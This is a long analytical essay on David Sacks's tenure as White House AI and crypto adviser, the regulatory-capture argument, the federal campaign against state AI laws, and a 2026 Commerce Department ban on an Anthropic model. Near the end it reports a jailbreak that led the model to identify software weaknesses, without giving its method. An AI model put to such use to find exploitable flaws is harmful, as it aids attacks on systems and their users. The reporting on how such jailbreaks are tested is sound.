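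Sacks spoke in prime time at the party's convention in Milwaukee on 15 July, and used his six and a half minutes to attack American policy on Ukraine. National Review quotes him as saying that Biden had "provoked, yes provoked" the Russian invasion with talk of expanding NATO. Mediaite's *Pro-Trump Entrepreneur David Sacks Brutally Roasted for ‘Bombing’ in RNC Speech* describes him pausing for applause that did not come. He seems to have largely chosen the subject himself. According to Justice (2024), in *David Sacks Shares What It Was Like To Trash ‘Forever Wars’*, the organisers sent him some ideas, he "completely rewrote" the speech, and they mostly let him do as he liked. He did not use his largest audience to campaign against AI regulation, which suggests that it was not his main cause that summer.

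Earlier that day Trump had chosen Senator J. D. Vance of Ohio as his running mate. Vance was also making a version of the capture argument. Improve the News quotes him that July saying AI regulations would make it "harder for new entrants" to innovate. Vance and Sacks were friends, so either may have influenced the other, but from mid-July someone closer to Trump than Sacks could explain the idea to him.

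### What Trump announced

Trump (2024) announced in *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump* that Sacks would guide policy on AI and cryptocurrency and make America "the clear global leader in both areas". Sacks would also protect free speech online and "steer us away from Big Tech bias and censorship". He would work on a legal framework to give the crypto industry "the clarity it has been asking for", and lead the president's council of science and technology advisers.

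Trump gave Sacks a specific task on crypto but none on AI, apart from keeping America ahead. He did not mention Biden's order, the dangers of AI, or regulatory capture. He complained that Big Tech restricted speech, not that it shut out competitors. Sacks later linked the two complaints, though Trump did not. They can be connected because a company with no serious competitors can annoy customers who dislike its politics with little risk of losing them.

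The omission is weak evidence, because presidents use such announcements to praise their pick and seldom give their full reasons. Still, Trump mentioned the price Microsoft paid for Yammer. He also called All-In "the top podcast in Tech", but described it as a place where Sacks and his friends discuss "economic, political and social issues".

The promise to the crypto industry is also awkward for the hosts' argument. In 2023 they had treated AI companies' requests for regulation as a sign of self-interest, but now Trump was offering an industry the rules it had asked for. Sacks had explained on All-In in November that crypto companies wanted a clear test for when their products counted as commodities, which would put them under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) instead of the more aggressive Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An industry that asks for a particular regulator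 is doing what Stigler's theory predicts. The companies could reply that the law was unclear and they needed to know what was legal, but an AI lab can make the same reply.

### An adviser without authority

The job was new, and nobody outside Trump's circle knew how much power it would carry. Sacks would be a special government employee, limited to 130 days of work a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024). He had said on a recent episode that he probably couldn't take a full-time post because of a "key man" clause, a legal term tying him to the funds of his firm, Craft Ventures, but that an advisory role might be possible. Craft said he would not leave, and he later received ethics waivers for his investments.

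Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI, Crypto Czar Faces ‘Tough Job’ to Promote Industries* (2024) reported that Sacks, as a White House adviser, had "no legal authority". He could not repeal a rule, block a bill or order an agency to act. Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman who liked Sacks's "pro-tech tendencies", doubted that a crypto czar would matter much, because the SEC and the CFTC made the important decisions. Trump had already picked Paul Atkins, a crypto advocate, to run the SEC.

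But a White House adviser can have considerable influence without any formal power. Mintz's *Trump Taps David Sacks as AI and Crypto Czar*, a law firm's briefing from the following week, gives the example of Tim Wu, who helped run Biden's competition policy from inside the White House. The administration held regular meetings of cabinet members and agency heads on the subject. Such an adviser depends on the president's trust and on other officials' belief that he has it. This gave Trump a good reason to choose someone he and his closest allies already knew, whatever that person thought about AI licences.

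Sacks stepped down in March 2026 because of the limit on working days. He told Bloomberg Television that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. The 130-day limit counts only days worked, so he was able to stay in the post for more than a year.

### Money, friends and crypto

The fundraiser is the most obvious explanation for the appointment. Bloomberg Government described Sacks as one of Trump's most prominent supporters and fundraisers in Silicon Valley. He declared his support later than many Republicans but before most people of his standing in the technology industry, and he brought others with him. In December, neither Bloomberg Government nor Axios reported evidence that this got him the job, such as an aide's account of the decision or a sign that he and Trump had discussed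 a post while he was raising money. Money also can't explain why Trump picked Sacks over the guests who had paid $300,000, though organising such an evening is a bigger favour than attending it.

His friendships narrow the field of likely candidates further. He had worked with Musk and Peter Thiel at PayPal and written a book with Thiel. Axios thought the appointment strengthened both men's influence in government. Vance had called Sacks one of his "closest friends in the tech world", according to Blockworks' *Podcaster David Sacks cinches top crypto job in Trump Administration*. Vance also had reason to be grateful to Sacks. Packer told NPR that Sacks and Donald Trump Jr. had helped bring Vance into Trump's inner circle, and he writes in The Atlantic that Vance's attendance at the June fundraiser helped settle his selection as running mate. Sacks was at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home,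 on Election Day, The Verge (2024) reported. There is no report of Musk, Thiel or Vance recommending him for the job. At least one of them was probably asked, but that is a guess.

One reason to think crypto explains the appointment is that Trump mentioned it as something Sacks would work on. In his first term Trump had said that the value of digital assets was "based on thin air", but by the summer of 2024 he was courting the industry. Mintz repeats a claim that Sacks changed Trump's mind. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because Mathews describes Trump promoting NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, at a Mar-a-Lago event in May, before Sacks's fundraiser. Sacks was also an odd choice if Trump chiefly wanted a crypto expert, since his firm, Craft, had made only a few crypto investments. Axios reported that Trump had been considering an AI czar and might add crypto to the role, which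 suggests that AI was not an afterthought.

The podcast probably mattered too, but less directly. It gave Sacks a weekly audience of investors and founders, a place to advertise his "preference cascade", and an interview to offer Trump during the campaign. Trump evidently valued the show enough to praise it in his announcement. But the reporting from that December doesn't quote any campaign adviser saying that All-In had influenced donors or voters, or that Trump had heard Sacks on AI and liked what he heard, which would be better evidence.

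### Did his views on AI matter?

Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order and was unlikely to give the job to someone who wanted to keep it, so opposition to strict AI regulation was probably a condition of getting the post. But Sacks could have met that condition without mentioning incumbents. He could have argued, as Friedberg did, that governments should regulate outcomes rather than methods, or that strict rules would help China. There is no sign that Trump cared which argument Sacks used.

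The other All-In hosts allow a rough comparison. Palihapitiya co-hosted the same fundraiser, but in 2023 he had called for an FDA for AI. Friedberg attacked Biden's order at least as fiercely as Sacks, but he did not host the fundraiser. Trump made neither of them his AI czar, although NPR reported that one of Sacks's co-hosts later joined the science council. This is consistent with the job requiring both political service and the right opinions. But Trump may instead have chosen the host closest to Vance and Musk, and the other two may not have wanted the job.

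A weaker claim is that the argument made Sacks acceptable to Trump's movement, which distrusted the technology industry. Sacks was a rich investor who would be advising the president on that industry's rules, and the capture argument let him oppose regulation as an enemy of big companies. This is plausible, but his attacks on censorship had served the same purpose since 2021, and Trump singled those out. Republicans in Congress gave other reasons for welcoming him. Representative French Hill of Arkansas, whom Mintz quotes, looked forward to "bolstering innovation" and keeping America in the lead. The argument also didn't win over the populists for long. By 2026 Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was telling Packer that Sacks had favoured the technology industry so blatantly that he was defeating his own cause.

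The argument may have had more influence on investors. Andreessen says that at a White House meeting in May 2024, Biden's officials told him and his partner that AI would be limited to a few large, heavily regulated companies, with no place for start-ups. The two men then decided in the car park to support Trump. Former officials disputed this account, telling Packer that those present had only predicted where such an expensive technology was heading. One said Andreessen "needed a conversion story".

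If Andreessen's account is accurate, one of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley backed Trump because he feared that incumbents would be protected. That fear would then have been important to the coalition that Sacks later represented in Washington. But Andreessen made his decision before Sacks's fundraiser, and he attributes it to the officials, not the podcast. In July 2024, Mathews explained the industry's shift without mentioning AI rules. She pointed to the lack of stock market listings, the government's challenges to mergers, and the SEC's treatment of crypto.

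### First reactions

Others, including Mintz's lawyers, used Sacks's views to predict what he would do. The lawyers expected him to oppose regulation that might "stifle" AI, and took his selection as a sign that Trump would keep his campaign promises. Their summary of his opinions listed his dislike of censorship in AI models, his support for training models on public information, and his hope that start-ups would shake up the defence industry. It also mentioned an open AI ecosystem, which is close to his concern about incumbents, but left out his charge that the labs were seeking regulatory capture. By the time he took office, people knew that he opposed regulation, but only some of them knew his reasons.

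On the day of the announcement, the Center for AI Policy welcomed Sacks as "an experienced and thoughtful tech entrepreneur" and praised his "expertise and the curiosity" for the job, though it was the kind of organisation the hosts made fun of. It was a Washington advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI because of the risk of catastrophe. A small group that needs meetings with the White House has good reason to be polite to a new adviser, but the statement would still have been odd if the group already regarded him as its chief opponent. Sacks had not yet begun attacking the donors behind such groups.

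Sam Altman also congratulated Sacks on X, eighteen months after Sacks had accused him of seeking regulatory capture. Emilie Choi, chief operating officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase, called Sacks a "great pick" who had been "in crypto early". The sharpest criticism was personal and came from the investor Paul Graham, who wrote that Sacks was "an awful person". The two had a long-running quarrel over Sacks's treatment of a start-up founder.

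His co-hosts discussed the appointment in the All-In Podcast episode of 20 December. Friedberg asked Aaron Levie, the guest who had opposed SB 1047, what he thought. Levie had supported Kamala Harris but called Sacks a strong choice on AI because he had a "deregulation, anti regulation bent" at a time when rules might slow progress too much. He did not think Sacks was rescuing the industry from Biden. In his view, the executive order "didn't have a lot of teeth" and Arati Prabhakar, who ran Biden's science office, had been a good steward.

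The conversation then moved to crypto, which took up about nine of the thirteen minutes. Palihapitiya advised Sacks to begin with stablecoins, digital tokens that are each supposed to be backed by a dollar in reserve. He thought they could replace the card networks, which cost merchants about 3% of each payment, and that almost everyone would support this. He thought Bitcoin and the more speculative projects could wait until Sacks had some successes. Calacanis wanted to protect consumers by checking customers' identities and requiring people to pass a test before making risky investments.

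None of them said that Sacks would use the job to stop large companies from writing their own rules. Calacanis even hoped that regulation would drive customers away from Tether, an offshore stablecoin company with a long record of legal trouble. Palihapitiya had just named Tether and Circle as the two big suppliers of stablecoins, and Circle, an American company, stood to gain the customers Tether lost.

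## What did Sacks do with the argument in office?

Sacks started work at the White House in January 2025. Over the next fourteen months he worked on two executive orders, a national AI plan and two attempts to have Congress override state AI laws. The argument about incumbents appears in the plan, but officials more often justified these measures as ways to win a race with China, rid AI models of political bias or spare companies paperwork. The largest AI companies lobbied for the campaign against state laws, and some Republicans accused its supporters of protecting Big Tech.

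### The first order and Vance's speech

Three days after revoking Biden's executive order, Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The two main reasons he gave were to keep America's lead in AI and to ensure that AI systems were free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He didn't mention incumbents, start-ups or China.

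In the order, Trump gave Sacks and the president's science and national security advisers two tasks. The first was to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that hindered American "dominance" in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, so Sacks had a say in which rules they should repeal. The second task was to write an action plan within 180 days.

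Vice President JD Vance made the argument about incumbents at an international AI summit in Paris that February. In a recording on Dailymotion, he says that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation very often already have a market advantage. He says that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, leaders should ask whether the rules would help the public or the incumbent. He also warns of "massive players" using AI to censor people, connecting market power with censorship as Sacks had.

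Vance had made a similar argument before the election, so the speech isn't evidence that Sacks gave him the idea. Vance was also more careful than Sacks usually was, because he told leaders to question a company's motives without saying what the answer would be. But he left out the possibility that a rule could help both the company and the public.

### The ban on state laws

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. By early June, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee had replaced it with a milder version that would withhold federal broadband money from states that regulated AI, according to the consultancy FGS Global (2025).

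Sacks publicly supported the measure. According to AP's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* (2025), the conservative activist Mike Davis said that Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Senator Ted Cruz had also put significant pressure on Trump over it. Davis was fighting the measure and had texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral.

Supporters mostly said that differing state laws would burden small companies and help China. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a group of regional technology associations warned of higher compliance costs "particularly for startups and small businesses", which venture capitalists call "Little Tech".

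This is the fixed-cost argument again, multiplied by the number of states. Suppose complying with one state's law costs a company $200,000 a year, and 20 states pass laws that differ enough for the company to need separate work on each:

20 × $200,000 = $4 million

That would be 40% of spending for a start-up that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.4% for a lab that spends $1 billion. The calculation holds only if the laws apply to the start-up. SB 53, which California passed that September, exempts small developers from its main requirements, so 20 laws like it would still cost the start-up almost nothing. Overriding such laws mainly reduces the burden on the largest developers.

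Davis made this sort of objection more bluntly. On Steve Bannon's podcast, he called the measure an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" and told viewers to ring their senators. Sacks had said that Big Tech wanted regulation to keep rivals out, but Davis was saying that it wanted to escape regulation, which can also be regulatory capture.

Other Republicans gave different reasons. FGS Global names Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene among those who attacked the Senate version as federal overreach and a threat to states' rights. In 2023 Hawley had called for a federal licensing body for AI, so he did not object to federal regulation of the industry in general. Blackburn said in the Senate that Congress had failed to protect children online or secure copyright, and that the states had acted instead.

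On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had first proposed the idea, told AP that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans had made the difference. Sacks, who supported the measure, had used that hostility against the AI labs for two years.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. The research centre CSET lists three official authors: Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and acting national security adviser. Goldman credits the work to Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former Andreessen Horowitz partner.

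In the plan's introduction, Sacks and his co-authors quoted Vance's Paris speech, including his claim that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and gave it as a reason for Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order. The quotation appears in *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of excerpts that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published with its researchers' comments. But Sacks and his co-authors opened with the race for global dominance and organised the plan around innovation, infrastructure and international security. They did not accuse any lab of seeking regulation to protect itself.

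Some of their recommendations would have helped small companies compete. They endorsed open-weight models partly because start-ups can use them "without being dependent on a closed model provider", and they wanted the government to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. They also noted that a company needing large amounts of computing power often had to sign a long contract with one of the biggest cloud providers, and proposed a market where it could buy computing power for immediate or later use, as traders buy oil or grain.

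These proposals are the best evidence that Sacks cared about competition as well as deregulation. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS calls access to computing power one of the biggest barriers to entry in AI, and warns that a few large companies could become gatekeepers. A government that wanted to weaken the incumbents would therefore achieve more by making computing power cheaper for newcomers than by repealing a reporting duty. But the plan only recommended these steps, and left the work to agencies and to "collaboration with industry".

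The AI Action Plan also returned to state laws. Agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit that funding if the rules might make it less effective. The plan added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not restrict innovation too much. Chilukuri read the funding provision as an attempt to achieve through funding decisions what the Senate had just refused. The pressure on states would depend on which grants officials decided were related to AI.

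The administration launched the plan in Washington at "Winning the AI Race", an event hosted by All-In and the Hill and Valley Forum, a group of lawmakers and technology investors. Sacks appeared on stage as both the official responsible for the plan and a host of the podcast. "The consequences of losing the race are unthinkable," he said as the event began. His guests included Vance and the chief executives of Nvidia and AMD, which sell AI chips.

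On 9 August Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Part of his evidence was that five major American companies were "vigorously competing on frontier models". If so, nobody had yet captured the market, and critics could accuse the labs only of trying to. Thirteen months later he described Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly. The market may have changed that much in a year, but each description suited his role at the time, first as an official defending his record and then as a critic of two companies.

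### The October dispute with Anthropic

On 13 October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay in *Import AI 431*, based on a speech he had given (Clark, 2025). He compared people today to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes and furniture, but Clark said that people today find real creatures. He was afraid because he was optimistic that AI would keep improving. His fear did not depend on whether AI systems were conscious. Models had begun to behave as if they were aware of their own situation, and he took this as a symptom of something inside them that nobody could fully explain or predict.

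Clark wanted the labs to share more information and the public to press them for it. He did not propose a licence or a compute threshold in the essay.

Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "regulatory frenzy" in the states that was damaging start-ups. On All-In, according to MeriTalk, he complained that the states were encouraging "woke AI". He was referring to laws such as Colorado's, which aims to stop AI systems from discriminating against protected groups.

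His explanation of the state laws is hard to accept. By his own count, legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills and passed over a hundred. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), a story by NPR, says that most of the laws dealt with deepfakes or required companies to disclose more about their models. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but legislators did not need an AI lab to frighten them into banning fake pornography or fake election videos. A law against discrimination may also be clumsy or politically slanted even if no AI lab wanted it.

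Clark answered that Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard and that exemptions could protect small companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at greater length on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said he strongly agreed with Vance about encouraging helpful uses of AI, such as medical research, while limiting harmful ones. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, and said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) describes him as committed to speaking honestly about both risks and benefits.

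The point about customers only partly answers Sacks. Most AI start-ups build products on somebody else's model, and Anthropic gains when there are more of them, but a start-up that trains its own model or publishes one for others to use is a competitor. If rules drove such companies out, the remaining start-ups might have to buy more from Anthropic. The exemption in SB 53 is a stronger reply because it covers both kinds of start-up. Sacks would have needed to show that Anthropic had supported a different rule that hurt start-ups, and in October 2025 he did not name one.

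Neither side presented much evidence about motives. Sacks inferred a strategy from an essay and a lobbying position, while Amodei gave his word and listed areas where he agreed with the administration. A company that depends on government contracts and chip policy has reason to stress such agreement, whatever its leaders think.

### The order against state laws

In November Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led a new attempt to override state AI laws by adding a provision to the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the aim was to prevent regulation in New York and California. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" that month, according to a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (2026).

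Florida governor Ron DeSantis, whom Sacks had once backed for president, wrote on X that the proposal "takes away our sovereignty". He called putting it in the defence bill an insult to voters, according to a news story reposted on the blog intuitivefred888 (2025). Steve Bannon attacked the proposal on his podcast. Congressional leaders left it out of the bill. Soon afterwards, according to Nguyen in The Verge, word spread that Trump would sign an executive order instead.

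An early draft of the order had already angered Trump's populist supporters, because every agency carrying it out would have to consult Sacks. A policy adviser close to the White House told The Verge that "power grab" was too strong a term, but called it a "consolidation" of Sacks's power.

Sacks answered the Republican critics in a long post on 8 December. The conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2025), which largely sympathises with him, quotes much of it. He argued that developing a model in one state, training it in another and delivering it over the internet is "clearly interstate commerce", which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. He said states could still protect children and decide what happened to data centres in their own communities. He also told conservatives that laws in Republican states would do little to stop political bias in AI while California had the most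 market power and most of the industry.

The last point is his cleverest, but it weakens his complaint about a patchwork. If companies follow California's rules everywhere because they can't give up the California market, they face one strict set of rules rather than fifty. That might still be undemocratic, since voters in Florida have no say in who governs California. The constitutional point is less decisive than it sounds. Congress can override state laws on interstate commerce, but it had just declined to, and states may regulate many products that are made elsewhere and sold within their borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law on how farmers must house pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states.

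Trump signed the order on 11 December with Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz in the Oval Office. The full text is in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, Trump objected that state laws created 50 different sets of rules, which made compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", that they required developers to put "ideological bias" into models, and that they sometimes regulated companies beyond a state's borders. He presented these objections as part of a race with America's adversaries, but he did not argue that incumbents wanted the state laws or would profit from them.

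At the signing, Trump relied more on a comparison with China. "China is unified because they have one vote," he said, meaning President Xi Jinping's, according to NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws*. He also said investment would be impossible if companies needed 50 approvals from 50 states (ClickOrlando, 2025). Most existing state laws required disclosure or restricted particular uses of AI, and did not require developers to wait for approval.

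An executive order can't cancel a state law, so Trump used lawsuits and federal funding. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the most onerous laws, and states with laws on the list could then lose some of their federal broadband funding. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission had to consider whether federal rules could override certain state laws.

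Trump gave Sacks a role in six of the order's nine sections. Officials had to consult him on the lawsuits, the list, the conditions for grants and the work of the two commissions. He and Kratsios also had to draft a law for Congress. Their draft could not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, a state's own use of AI, or most aspects of data centres.

The next day Sacks made the start-up argument on Bloomberg television, saying that 50 sets of rules would be "hard for small companies and startups" (Insurance Journal, 2025). He called Colorado's law "probably the most excessive" and was unsure whether the administration would challenge California or New York.

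Colorado's 2024 AI law was a good example for his argument because it applied to businesses that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, as well as to the companies that developed the systems. It could therefore affect many companies besides the frontier labs. The frontier laws in California and New York are a poor example of a burden on start-ups, since they apply mainly to the largest developers. Whether the order helped start-ups or incumbents more thus depended on which laws the administration targeted.

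According to the same story, the order followed months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks had spent 2023 accusing OpenAI of seeking regulation to protect itself, and was now delivering a policy that OpenAI wanted. He could reply that a bad company can favour a good policy, and start-up investors wanted this one too. But he had often treated a company's support for a safety rule as grounds for suspicion, and by that reasoning he should have been suspicious of this policy as well.

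### Bannon's criticism

Bannon had gone to Mar-a-Lago that week to lobby against Sacks's policies. He told NPR that Sacks's judgement bothered him more than the conflicts of interest people saw in Sacks's investments. He thought Sacks cared about the growth of the technology industry and ignored public safety. He complained that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involved "ten times more regulations" than building one of the most dangerous technologies ever invented, and he wanted the labs to pause their work on superintelligence until people understood the risks better. Such a pause would have stopped the frontier labs altogether, so Bannon's hostility to Big Tech brought him close to the position of the people Sacks called doomers.

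He also feared that taxpayers would have to rescue the AI companies if investors lost confidence. A bailout protects incumbents more directly than any safety test, because the government keeps a failing company in business while new competitors have to succeed on their own. In November, Sacks wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that if one leading lab failed, others would take its place, which fits his belief in competition. A few weeks later he wrote that a reversal of the AI investment boom "would risk recession" and that the country could not afford to go backwards. He may have meant only that the boom was good for the economy, but officials usually justify bailouts this way. His critics also remembered that he had loudly called for the government to step in when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

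In a public conversation with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff in January 2026, Sacks warned that Americans' pessimism about AI could make them lose the race with China. Fortune (2026) reported the exchange and responded that the pessimism was not confined to one party, giving DeSantis as an example.

Congress still had not agreed on a federal standard by June 2026. That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set national rules. WLF concluded that overriding state laws would need a compromise between the parties, even though the president, Congress and the courts were all now involved.

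### Leaving the post

Sacks announced on 26 March 2026 that he was stepping down as czar, having reached the legal limit on his working days. An administration official confirmed this to the Daily Signal (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). Earlier that month, Sacks had said that America should "declare victory and get out" of its war with Iran, a rare public disagreement from such a senior official. Reuters mentions the remark but does not connect it with his departure, and the legal limit is enough to explain the timing.

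He and Kratsios became co-chairs of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council can study any area of technology and make recommendations, but agencies don't have to follow them. Its members include Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders of large technology companies. An advisory council needs people who understand the industry, though Sacks had complained in 2023 that such people were shaping Biden's policy.

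Sacks still comments on AI policy on X and All-In, and reporters still treat his remarks as a guide to the administration's thinking. But since March he has not had the formal role in carrying out policy that Trump's orders gave the czar.

### The Fable 5 ban

Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

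The department acted because of a reported jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The newsletter aicentral reported in *Reauthorized* that Amazon researchers had found a technique that led Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen turned up only a few minor, known weaknesses, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

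Sacks defended the ban the next day. In a post quoted in ANI's *US Govt's Export Controls on Anthropic Tied to Safety Fix* (2026), he said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak. The administration had asked Amodei to fix the model or withdraw it, and Sacks wrote that "Dario refused." He argued that the partner and the government both thought the problem was serious, and that playing it down did not fit Anthropic's image as a safety company. He hoped the government could lift the ban quickly. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding.

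This reversed their usual argument. In his essay that month, Amodei had wanted the government to have the power to block or reverse dangerous releases, but he objected when officials did this to his own company. He could fairly answer that he had asked for qualified outside testers and a stated standard, whereas the letter gave no details of the security concern. Investor.bg's *Anthropic спря достъпа до водещи АІ модели*, a Bulgarian report based on Bloomberg's, also quotes the company's objection that one narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

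Sacks's position is harder to defend. In 2023 he accused Biden of punishing AI for a "pre-crime", but Biden's order could not take a model off the market. Investor.bg describes the June directive as the Trump administration's most significant step yet to restrict the most advanced models, despite earlier assurances that it would not require licences for them. The government cited a risk of future attacks, and neither Sacks nor Anthropic mentioned anyone the jailbreak had harmed. Sacks could say that officials were responding to a test of a particular model, while Biden's order dealt with imagined dangers. That difference is real, but it is also a good argument for the kind of testing he opposes.

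The ban also fit poorly with his views on China. He had helped write a plan to make American AI the world's standard, but the directive cut off every foreign customer from one of America's best models overnight. aicentral reports that over the next two weeks, Anthropic showed that the same technique produced comparable results on its own older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A foreign business that lost Fable 5 could have switched to the Chinese model.

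While the ban lasted, OpenAI and Google had one fewer product to compete with. Nobody has reported that they asked for the ban. Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and stood to lose from the ban. Someone who judged the directive only by who gained would suspect the wrong companies. Sacks could make the same mistake when he judges a safety rule by whether it helps a lab.

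Critics of the ban included people who usually opposed AI regulation. Dean Ball, who had worked on the Action Plan at the White House, called it "simply cartoonish" and said he could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic in particular or came from extreme concern for national security (quoted in the newsletter thezvi, *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*). More than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the government to reverse the ban (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*). Political hostility may have played a part. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge blocked the label after finding that it served to punish the company for refusing the Pentagon's contract terms, but that ruling doesn't prove why the Commerce Department acted in June.

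Anthropic replaced Amodei as its chief negotiator with another co-founder, Tom Brown, and the talks became more technical. Lutnick withdrew the ban on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Ball explained the cost of such delays in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) reposted on his blog. A lab earns back much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts about 120 days, an 18-day ban uses up 15% of it. Ball added that companies were building enormous data centres, which Sacks considered essential to the economy, on the assumption that they could sell AI to the whole world. Ball's reasoning also supports what Sacks said in August about queues at a "DMV for AI", since a lab loses the same sales whether it waits for a tester or for the Commerce Department, although a company waiting for a tester would at least know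 what test it had to pass.
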